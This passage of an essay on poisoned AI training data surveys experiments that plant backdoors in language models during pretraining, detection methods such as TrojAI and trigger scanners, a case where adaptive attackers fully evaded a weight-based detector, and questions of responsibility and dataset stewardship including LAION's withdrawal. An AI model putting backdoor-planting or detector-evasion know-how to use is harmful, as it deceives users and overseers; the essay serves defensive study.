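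Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens containing 0.1% poisoned data, then trained them further on clean data in three stages. In the strongest version of the attack, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the finished models ran the planted command on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of test prompts, from smallest to largest. When the trigger was an unusual string, the rate rose with model size from 2.1% to 10.5%. Models pretrained without the poison never ran the command.

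Later training even helped bring out the behaviour, which hardly showed until instruction tuning had taught the model how to hold a conversation. The two remaining stages left it almost unchanged.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues measured a general preference between two brands, which ordinary conversation data might well weaken. Hu and colleagues measured a specific response to a specific cue, and if the cue never appears in the later training data, that data does not correct the response. Hu and colleagues also counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs only one success, but it gives higher percentages than a single-attempt measure would. Neither group trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one, so the direction of the trend at that scale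 is still unknown.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a training method that disturbs a model's internal activity. The method weakened backdoors in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

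### Testing would reveal a poisoned model

Ordinary tests are bad at detecting poisoned models. Alber and colleagues found that their corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks routinely used for medical language models. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to write gibberish when given a trigger, but without the trigger these models were no more likely to write gibberish than clean ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance among an enormous number of possible inputs.

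A bias without a trigger is easier to find in principle, because anyone who asks the right question will see it. But someone has to think to ask, for example, whether the model unfairly prefers one aircraft manufacturer.

Alber and colleagues checked each answer instead of the model. They compared medical statements in a model's output with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, 81.3% of the statements the check flagged were harmful, so nearly one in five was a false alarm. A hospital can use a check like this without access to the training data, but only if the subject has a reliable database to compare against, and most subjects don't.

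The largest effort to detect backdoors directly was TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from someone else and can't see the training data. Its teams developed two main methods:

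- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare. On large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing.

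Models sometimes learn bad shortcuts from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass, and this complicated both methods. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers, and a tester who finds one can't easily tell whether anybody put it there. A detector may therefore show that a model has a weakness without showing that anyone tampered with its data, which makes it harder to assign responsibility.

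Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be built from abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

Work published since then is more encouraging about simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the data used to poison them. It lets the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for fragments of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the scanner's results on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Where the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged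 one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 about a quarter of the time. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

The scanner depends on the model being able to generate the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was a theme, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor.

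*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) revives the idea of identifying a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights alone. Its method named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. When the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to evade it, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. In eight of those cases the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, so a better search might recover it, but an attacker might then adapt again. The experiment also used backdoors added by fine-tuning, where the tampering is recent and concentrated. Pretraining would mix a backdoor in with what the model learns from trillions of other tokens.

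Another possibility is to catch the bad behaviour as it begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to tell imminent misbehaviour from normal operation. They did this almost perfectly in controlled models, without being given the trigger. For models that act on a computer, Hu and colleagues favour the simpler safeguard of restricting which commands the models can run and asking a person to approve the risky ones. This works even if nobody ever finds the backdoor, and the deployer can do it alone.

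Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several known rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. Outsiders cannot run this test, which would measure at full scale what experiments so far have had to estimate from small models. It would also provide realistic backdoors for testing detection methods.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a major model this way

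Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in two image datasets and found none. They searched for domains that had changed hands since each dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset with 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to answer every image request with an advertisement. They found two more by comparing exact hashes, but in both cases the original owner had briefly let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, they inspected a sample of a few thousand domains and saw nothing malicious.

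That search covered expired domains in two datasets and ended in 2023 at the latest. It couldn't have found a planted comment or a well-timed Wikipedia edit. The later experiments are demonstrations in which Alber, Graf, Hu, Souly, Zhang and their colleagues all poisoned data they controlled. None of this work, which runs to November 2026, includes a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning the pretraining of a major model. Some website owners openly serve junk to crawlers in protest, but that doesn't show that any model has been poisoned.

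To confirm a case of poisoning, someone would have to find the poisoned text, show that it was in the corpus, and connect it to something the model does. Outsiders can sometimes find the text, but for most commercial models, only the developer can check whether it was in the corpus. A developer that found it there could choose not to tell anyone.

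## What makes someone responsible for a tampered dataset

No attack on a major model has been confirmed, so arguments about responsibility have to use invented cases. Suppose someone breaks into dozens of medical websites and alters 250 pages to list twice the safe dose of a rarely used drug. A nonprofit copies the pages into a public corpus. A developer trains a model on the corpus and sells it to a hospital as a tool for advising doctors. A doctor asks the model for the dose and prescribes the amount in its answer, a nurse gives the injection, and the patient's kidneys fail.

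The figure of 250 pages comes from the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, and nobody has shown that this many pages would teach a model a false dose. The drug's rarity helps the tamperer because the corpus has few correct pages to outweigh the altered ones.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the patient's injury could be asking any of five questions. Here each has a different answer.

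| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | The nurse, among others | She gave the injection |
| Who is to blame? | The tamperer | The tamperer chose to falsify medical advice |
| Whose job was it to prevent it? | The developer | It told the hospital that it screens medical pages |
| Who has to answer for it? | The hospital's medical director | Hospital rules require the director to explain serious injuries to the family |
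| Who has to pay? | The hospital's insurer | Its contract covers injuries to patients |

The nurse, the tamperer, the doctor, the developer and the maintainer all caused the injury, but the nurse did nothing wrong. She is therefore not to blame on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which requires fault as well as causation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses his account as a starting point.

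Someone who is accountable for something owes an explanation to people who are entitled to demand one and may be able to impose a penalty. Cooper and colleagues point out that this duty can fall on someone who did not directly cause the harm, perhaps because of their rank, their money or their ability to explain what happened. For example, a medical director may have to answer for harm caused by a chatbot they never used.

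These distinctions are fairly standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces many discussions to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated four senses of responsibility: having the duties of a role, causing something, being liable to pay or be punished, and having the mental capacity to be responsible at all. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) calls causation a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. That holds for blame and punishment but not for every duty to pay, since the insurer owes money only because it agreed to.

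The Stanford entry also warns that people often treat responsibility as just liability. If everyone argues about who should compensate the patient, they may not ask who should have been checking the corpus.

### The problem of many hands

In a real case, it would be much harder to find out what happened, because many people would have handled the data and each could blame someone else. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone collectively.

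Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She found it at four levels:

- Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a program.
- Different groups write different parts of it.
- The program depends on other programs.
- The hardware can fail too.

Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, add that developers now build on models that are themselves the work of many hands. They still think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing a harm to its source. *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic and lists nine kinds of condition under which nobody can be held accountable, including divided responsibility within an organisation. The AI supply chain also involves many organisations. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 in public documents, although these include chipmakers and investors as well as data suppliers.

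Responsibility is also hard to assign when the poisoned pages are spread across many websites. Suppose 200 of the 250 altered pages would have been enough to teach the model the false dose. The owner of a website with five of the 250 could truthfully say that better security there would not have stopped the model from learning it, and so could the owner of every other site with only a few.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes. Without the 50 surplus pages, the model would learn the false dose only if all the remaining pages were there, so each website owner's poor security is part of the cause.

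Whether the owners are to blame depends on what they knew and what choices they had. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that a subordinate's mistake was of a probable kind, even if the executive did not foresee the exact mistake.

### What each party can see, and whether they look

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that earlier work on the problem of many hands concentrated too much on single organisations. AI systems now often come from several companies, connected by the data that passes between them. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. "Accountability horizon" is their term for the point beyond which a party cannot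 see.

The hospital knows who the developer is and may know the name of the corpus, but it doesn't know which websites the pages came from. The website owners can't tell that a hospital will one day rely on their pages.

This makes it difficult to assess risks, because someone has to know both how the system was made and how people will use it. The hospital has a list of its drugs but can't search the corpus for them. The developer can, but doesn't know which drugs the hospital will ask about, so the two would have to work together to find the altered pages.

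Cobbe and colleagues based the accountability horizon on an argument about how supply chains work and did not try to measure it. They were writing mainly about AI services that companies use over the internet, where the suppliers can change from one use to the next. A pretraining corpus, by contrast, stays the same once training is over, so a developer that kept a copy can still search it. How much the developer knows about the corpus therefore depends partly on whether it does so.

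Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

One engineer who had built a translation demo from existing components believed that the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed it. All he said about the data was that it "was taken from official available sources". A student working on cancer detection didn't know how the X-ray machine had produced his images, so it was hard for him to understand the limits of his dataset.

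Another participant did look at her team's data. A client had asked the team to track objects in videos of garment workers, and in the footage she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would be used to monitor their breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the data.

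They connect the general attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people working on one part don't need to understand the inner workings of the others. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they give checking a dataset for bias as an example of work that is easy to treat as someone else's job. Their sample was small and recruited partly through existing contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. An engineer who believes that something isn't their job may also be wrong.

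### Four criteria for choosing between them

When everyone points to someone else, it helps to have criteria for deciding between them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose allocating responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. Contribution doesn't separate the parties very well here, because they all contributed. A better set for this purpose keeps knowledge and control, adds benefit, and measures the capacity to prevent harm by its cost:

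- **Knowledge:** what a party knew about the risk, or should have known.
- **Control:** what it could have changed.
- **Benefit:** what it gained from the activity that created the risk. Cooper and colleagues note that civil law often takes this into account.
- **Cheapness of prevention:** how much it would have cost that party to avoid the harm, compared with the others.

The last criterion comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, whether or not anyone was at fault. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed suggested that when nobody is sure who the cheapest cost avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever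 can most easily pay the right party to take the precaution.

Whether someone deserves blame depends mostly on what they knew and what they could control. It would be unfair to blame the nurse for trusting a dose she had no reason to doubt, or a hospital for pages it couldn't remove. Benefiting from the data and being able to prevent the harm cheaply are better reasons for making someone pay, even if they did nothing wrong. People who disagree about who is "responsible" may therefore just be weighting these criteria differently.

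### The case for the developer

The argument for placing responsibility on the developer has five premises:

1. The developer chooses what to train on, and nobody forces it to use pages it can't vouch for.
2. It knows that outsiders can tamper with web pages, because researchers have demonstrated this publicly since 2023.
3. It gains more from the model than the people who supplied the pages do.
4. It is the last party that can remove a page before training, and removing the effects afterwards may mean retraining from scratch.
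5. Someone who knowingly exposes other people to a risk for their own gain, and could reduce that risk, is responsible if they don't.

The obvious objection is that nobody can inspect trillions of tokens, and a duty that nobody can carry out isn't a reasonable duty.

But the fifth premise only requires the developer to reduce the risk. A program can search the corpus for drug doses and compare them with a medical reference, so a pharmacist only has to read the pages that disagree with it. The developer also chose the size of the corpus and can't use it as an excuse, just as a caterer who accepts more orders than the kitchen can keep refrigerated can't blame the number of meals.

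This reply has limits, because neither filters nor standard tests are good at catching poisoned data. A developer could do everything currently known to help and still train on the altered pages. The developer would then be hard to blame, although its profits might still justify making it pay. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which means having to pay even when not at fault.

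The third premise also doesn't apply to everyone. Ai2 gives its models away, so the argument from benefit is much weaker for it than for a company that sells access to a chatbot.

### The case for the dataset maintainer

The maintainer handles the pages before any of the developers do. If it removes the false doses, everyone who later downloads the corpus benefits. Otherwise, twenty developers would each have to remove them. The maintainer also chose which pages to include and published the corpus for people to train on. The argument for holding it responsible is that anyone who invites others to rely on something should make it safe if they can do so more easily than those others can.

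Many maintainers gain little or nothing from their work. Common Crawl gives its data away, and some smaller datasets depend on volunteers. If a nonprofit risked having to pay for a hospital injury, it might reasonably stop publishing its data. Developers would then rely more on private crawls, which outsiders can't examine.

Volunteers earn nothing from the datasets they maintain. That is a strong objection to making them pay, but a weaker one to giving them any duties. Someone who hands out free soup still shouldn't serve soup they know has gone off. Unpaid maintainers can reasonably be expected to publish hashes, be honest about what they have checked and respond to reports of problems, though what they actually do varies. More expensive checks could still be their job if the developers who benefit pay for them.

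Some maintainers aren't volunteers. Hugging Face is a company, and Ai2 trains its own models on the corpus it publishes. A maintainer can also take on a larger duty by vouching for its data. If it announces that it has screened the medical pages, developers may skip their own check, so a false claim makes the corpus more dangerous.

### The case for the tamperer alone

Many people's first reaction will be that the person who falsified the doses is responsible and everyone else is a victim. The argument goes like this:

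1. Only the tamperer intended to put false doses on the pages.
2. Everyone else acted in good faith, even if some of them were careless.
3. When someone freely and deliberately does wrong, that choice breaks the chain between the harm and other people's carelessness.

So only the tamperer is responsible. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of the third premise in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that we should normally stop tracing causes back when we reach a free act intended to cause harm.

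The usual objection is that a foreseeable wrong doesn't break the chain of responsibility, especially if someone had the job of guarding against it. A night guard who leaves a bank unlocked can't escape blame by pointing to the burglar, because burglars are the reason the bank hired a guard. Likewise, a developer that says it screens medical pages for tampering can't escape blame by pointing to the person who tampered with them.

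Defenders of the tamperer-only view can reply that the burglar is foreseeable because burglaries are common, while nobody has confirmed an attack of this kind on a major model. Reed and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, can't be foreseen unless the system is transparent or explainable. But Selbst is discussing AI errors in general, and tampering has been demonstrated in detail. Carlini and colleagues also published what it would cost. A developer today can't reasonably say that it never thought of an attack, though it can reasonably say that it doesn't know how likely one is.

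The order of events is also a problem. A deliberate wrong usually breaks the causal chain when it comes after someone else's carelessness, as the burglary comes after the guard leaves. Here the tamperer altered the pages first, and the developer later trained on them without checking. The third premise is a better defense for a website owner with a weak password, or for the maintainer of an index dataset whose images someone replaced after it published the list.

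The tamperer can be entirely to blame for falsifying the pages, but that doesn't excuse the developer for not checking them. If nobody ever identifies the tamperer, holding only that person responsible leaves the patient without an explanation or compensation.

### The case for everyone, in shares

Several parties contributed to the injury through what they did or failed to do. Each could have made it less likely, but none of them knew or controlled everything. Reed and colleagues argue that holding one party solely responsible would make it liable for things it didn't know about or control. So it seems fair to divide responsibility according to what each could have done to make the injury less likely.

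Cobbe and colleagues favour distributing responsibility this way, but not equally. Some parties only provide supporting services that don't affect the outcome, and nobody is responsible for the entire chain. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) borrows from strict liability to deal with harms that many people's actions cause together.

Thompson, however, warns that if everyone is responsible, probably nobody will act. A developer with 15% of the blame may wait for the others. Thompson also points out that individual faults don't necessarily add up to the whole harm. Several people's small mistakes can together cause a disaster, and the blame they each deserve may seem far too little in total. If compensation followed blame exactly, the patient could have complete kidney failure and be paid only part of the cost.

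Separating payment from blame solves the patient's problem, because one party can pay the patient in full and then recover what it can from the others. Dividing responsibility into tasks works better against inaction than dividing it into percentages. A developer can more easily ignore 15% of a general duty to keep data safe than the job of searching for false doses before each training run.

### The case for public bodies

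Governments should assign those tasks because no private party can see the whole chain, and none receives the full benefit of checking, since a clean corpus also helps its competitors. A public body could require each party to disclose what it checked, and could pay for checks that benefit everyone. If it has the power and knowledge to fix a defect in the system but doesn't use them, it shares responsibility for the consequences.

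Thompson's proposal for organisations supports this argument. He suggests examining past failures mainly to prevent new ones, then naming particular people to oversee the organisation's structure and recommend changes. If they neglect that job, they can be blamed for the next failure, even if many people caused it. The overseers have to be independent and know the organisation well.

Those two requirements can conflict, as Thompson acknowledges. The people who understand pretraining data mostly work for AI developers, and an overseer who relies on them for information may become reluctant to criticise them. Public bodies also have political reasons to avoid assigning blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 published a 567-page report but held no individual accountable. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

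An overseer of training data could ask a developer which checks it ran, on what data and with what results, and bring in outsiders to repeat some of them, without having to judge millions of pages itself. That still requires expertise, but much less than building the model. Holding the overseer responsible doesn't excuse the developer, any more than the existence of food inspectors excuses a restaurant. It also makes sense only if the overseer has the necessary powers. Where no such body exists, the complaint is against the legislators who could have created one.

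### What it would have cost to check

Applying the criteria to the hospital requires costs and probabilities, and **the ones used here are all invented** to show how the comparison works. Suppose 20 developers train models on the corpus, and 100 hospitals use those models.

| Who acts | What they do | Cost for each | Cost if all of them do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Secure their accounts | $200 | $2 billion for 10 million sites |
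| The maintainer | Search the corpus for drug doses and compare them with a medical reference | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Developers | Do the same search on their own copies | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Hospitals | Ask the model about the 500 drugs they stock and have a pharmacist check the answers | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Developers, after the injury | Retrain from scratch | $5 million | $100 million |

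Securing one website costs less than the other measures, but nobody knows in advance which sites the tamperer will choose, so preventing the attack at that stage would require securing practically all of them. This doesn't settle whether site owners owe anything to the people who scrape their sites.

A search costs less than 1% as much as retraining, so it may seem obvious that the developer should do it. But the developer pays for the search every time, and for retraining only if someone has tampered with the corpus. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, the search would catch the altered pages half the time, and each affected developer would lose $5 million on retraining and $2 million on compensation for an injured patient. The expected saving for one developer is:

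0.01 × 0.5 × $7,000,000 = $35,000

That saving is less than the $40,000 the search would cost, so a developer thinking only of its own money would skip the search. If the developer didn't have to compensate the patient, the saving would fall to $25,000 and it would have even less reason to check.

One search by the maintainer protects all 20 developers:

20 × $35,000 = $700,000

Now the search saves more than 17 times its cost. It would be worth doing even if the chance of tampering were about 1 in 1,750, whereas a developer working alone would need a chance of at least about 1 in 88. Since nobody knows the real chance, this difference is more informative than the 1% I made up.

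The maintainer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider among those who could check the corpus, but it gets none of the $700,000. Calabresi and Melamed's suggestion fits well here, because developers who have to bear the losses have a reason to pay the maintainer $2,000 each for the search. With 20 developers, some may still hope that the others will pay, so they might need a contract or a regulator to organise the payments.

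The hospital's test is worth considering separately because it would catch a wrong dose whatever the cause, including model errors unrelated to tampering. The hospital could also check each of the model's answers against a medical database in real time, as Alber and colleagues did. A one-off test could miss a backdoor that appears only after an unusual trigger, but in this case the doctor simply asked for the dose.

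The hospital could also share its list of drugs with the developer. If 1,000 pages in the corpus mention the drug in question, a pharmacist spending three minutes on each could check them all in 50 hours, without a sophisticated way of detecting poisoned data.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Once the patient is injured, the hospital can stop the harm in minutes by switching the chatbot off. Only the developer can correct the model, and neither step compensates the patient.

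On these facts, the tamperer deserves the most blame, followed by the developer. The developer knew that tampering was possible, controlled what it trained on, made money from the model and could have paid for a cheap search. It had also told the hospital that it screened medical pages. If it hadn't screened them, it should be held responsible for that and be the first to pay compensation, whatever a court would decide. The hospital shares some of the blame if it let doctors rely on the model for doses without testing it, because it knew which drugs it used and could afford the test. The maintainer could have prevented the injury at the lowest cost, but it had made no promises, earned no money and knew nothing about the hospital. The case for blaming it is weak unless someone had warned it about the pages or paid it to check them.

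Small changes to the facts would change these judgments. If the developer had run the search carefully and still missed the altered pages, it would be hard to blame the developer, though it might still be fair to make it pay compensation. If the developer had given the model away with a clear warning not to use it for doses, and the hospital had ignored the warning, the hospital would be much more responsible than the developer.

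## What dataset maintainers and hosts owe after release

Maintainers can't control a dataset once other people have copied it, but they can still do some things that nobody else is well placed to do. They plausibly have a duty to give users a way to check their copies, warn them about defects, correct or withdraw the data, and keep old versions identifiable so that users know which one they have. Maintainers have had to do all four in recent years, and the hardest part has usually been reaching people who already had the data.

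### Letting users check their copies

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied that someone could swap the listed images, and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. They also wrote patches that let the download program img2dataset check the hashes. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted the checks, though there may be fewer than six such maintainers, because LAION was responsible for four of the ten datasets.

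Maintainers of new datasets didn't pick up the habit of publishing cryptographic hashes. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out in 2023, after the researchers had first released their paper, and each lists hundreds of millions of images without hashes. Hashing an image takes a fraction of a second, so computing time is a poor excuse for a maintainer who had already downloaded the images.

Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, include hashes, but their maintainers never supplied an official download program that checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all third-party download programs ignored the hashes. A maintainer who wants users to verify their copies therefore has to provide or recommend a tool that checks hashes by default, which img2dataset does not.

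Nobody seems to have repeated the count of datasets since, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, still describe AI systems as depending on software with weak integrity mechanisms. They also point to tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which let a team link a training run to an exact version of a dataset. These tools help a developer track its own copy, but they can't show whether that copy matches what the maintainer examined.

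Official download tools also reach few users. Common Crawl's *Announcing the First Stable Release of CC-Downloader* (2026) gives download figures for the ten most-used programs between February 2025 and June 2026. Common Crawl's tool accounted for 13.8 of about 411 pebibytes, or 3.4%, while a general-purpose Python library accounted for 138 pebibytes. Any check built into Common Crawl's tool would miss almost all of this traffic.

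### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B's maintainer had to respond to a serious defect, the presence of illegal images in the dataset. This wasn't tampering, but a maintainer who discovered poisoned images would have to take much the same steps.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). His team compared fingerprints of the listed images with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view any. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that the team found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images. LAION cites a lower figure from the same research, 1,008 links that were still live and led to actual or likely abuse images.

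LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before the report came out, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg and not from Stanford, which it said had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally tell the affected organisation first, as Carlini and colleagues did, so that it has time to fix the problem before everyone knows where to look.

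LAION knew about the general risk, though. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of collecting such images. LAION had written filters to remove them, but the filters missed some. LAION had drawn its links from Common Crawl, whose director, Rich Skrenta, told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took. In its own legal disclaimer, LAION in turn declines any responsibility for what users find at the links.

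To clean the dataset, LAION obtained more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against image swapping because of the poisoning research. The comparison found 2,236 matching links, more than half of them probably dead, and nobody at LAION had to open any of them. Without its own hashes, LAION would have had to download billions of images again, including the illegal ones.

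LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. It still has 5.5 billion entries. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its filters rated as high-risk. Anyone with an old copy can therefore delete the entries missing from the new release without learning which of them were illegal, whereas a list of the illegal links would have shown people where to find abuse images. A maintainer could use the same method to remove poisoned pages without identifying them.

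The 2023 hashes also let users of Re-LAION-5B reject any image that has changed since LAION hashed it. An image swapped in the months between LAION's collection of the links in 2022 and the hashing would still pass. LAION used MD5, an older hash function for which researchers can make two different files with the same hash. That weakness would mostly help someone who controlled an image before LAION hashed it.

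### What happened to the copies and the models

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the images in full had abuse material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it. In *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory warned that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data. LAION cannot tell how many people followed its advice.

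Models trained on LAION-5B took even longer to be taken down. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported Stanford's recommendation that these models "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before Re-LAION-5B came out. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company Runway removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. By then many people had the model on their own computers, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had already told O'Brien and Hadero that it could not be taken back.

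LAION could withdraw its list within a day, but cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Only their developers could correct those models, and only if they knew about the defect. The maintainer's warning is therefore more important than the corrected release, at least for developers who have already finished training.

Earlier withdrawals had the same problem. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of well-known people) and DukeMTMC (images from cameras on a university campus), were removed from their official sites in 2019 after criticism. Researchers kept using both. They could get copies from other sites, or use derivative datasets that contained the same images under another name.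 Peng and colleagues attributed this partly to unclear withdrawals. If a dataset's page vanishes without explanation, someone who finds a copy elsewhere may assume that the link broke.

Maintainers and hosts would do better to leave a withdrawn dataset's page up, with the reason for the withdrawal, the hashes of the withdrawn files and instructions for people who have copies. Someone who found an unlabelled copy could then recognise it from the hashes.

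Derivative datasets are harder to deal with because their users may never visit the original page. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest LAION lists in full and tend to use smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which is drawn almost entirely from the English part of LAION-5B. A warning from LAION helps these users only if whoever made the selection passes it on, so anyone who publishes a derivative dataset has a duty to follow announcements about the original.

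It also helps if the maintainer knows who its users are. People have to give their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download Re-LAION-5B. This puts off some casual users, but it gives LAION a list of people to contact if it finds another defect.

### Fixed archives and removal requests

The duty to let users check a dataset can conflict with the duty to correct it, because removing even one page changes the file's hash.

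Common Crawl has been arguing with publishers about removing their articles from its archives. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archives still held articles from publishers whose removal requests Common Crawl had agreed to. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Common Crawl had described one removal as about 50% complete, but Reisner found no content files modified since 2016.

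Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), published the same day, denied that the organization had lied to publishers. It explained that Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a format that libraries and archivists also use, and can't edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. The document added that an empty search result reflects how Common Crawl builds the index and doesn't show what it has stored.

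A publisher who asked for a page to be removed and then searched the index for it would reasonably conclude that it was gone, even though developers could still download it in the original files. Hiding a page from the index may stop people from looking it up individually, but it does not keep the page from developers who process whole crawls to pretrain models.

Common Crawl is only partly right about integrity. As the maintainer, it can authorise a removal and set a new reference version. The trade body News Media Alliance pointed out in its letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) that Common Crawl's terms of use give it the right to remove any crawled content at any time. A removal would break the match with old hashes and any index that records where each page sits inside a file. Repairing those across more than a hundred crawls would be a lot of work for a small team,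 but that is a practical objection rather than one about integrity.

The usual solution is to give the changed files a new version. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for detecting dog droppings, does this automatically by using storage that identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so nobody can change a file without changing its identifier. Even if a maintainer deleted the old files and kept only their hashes, users could still identify an old copy and see that a newer version exists and why.

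Replacing a file under its old name is riskier. An NVIDIA tool for downloading Common Crawl skips any completed file that isn't empty when a user resumes an interrupted download. If Common Crawl had removed a page from one of those files in the meantime, the user would keep the old version.

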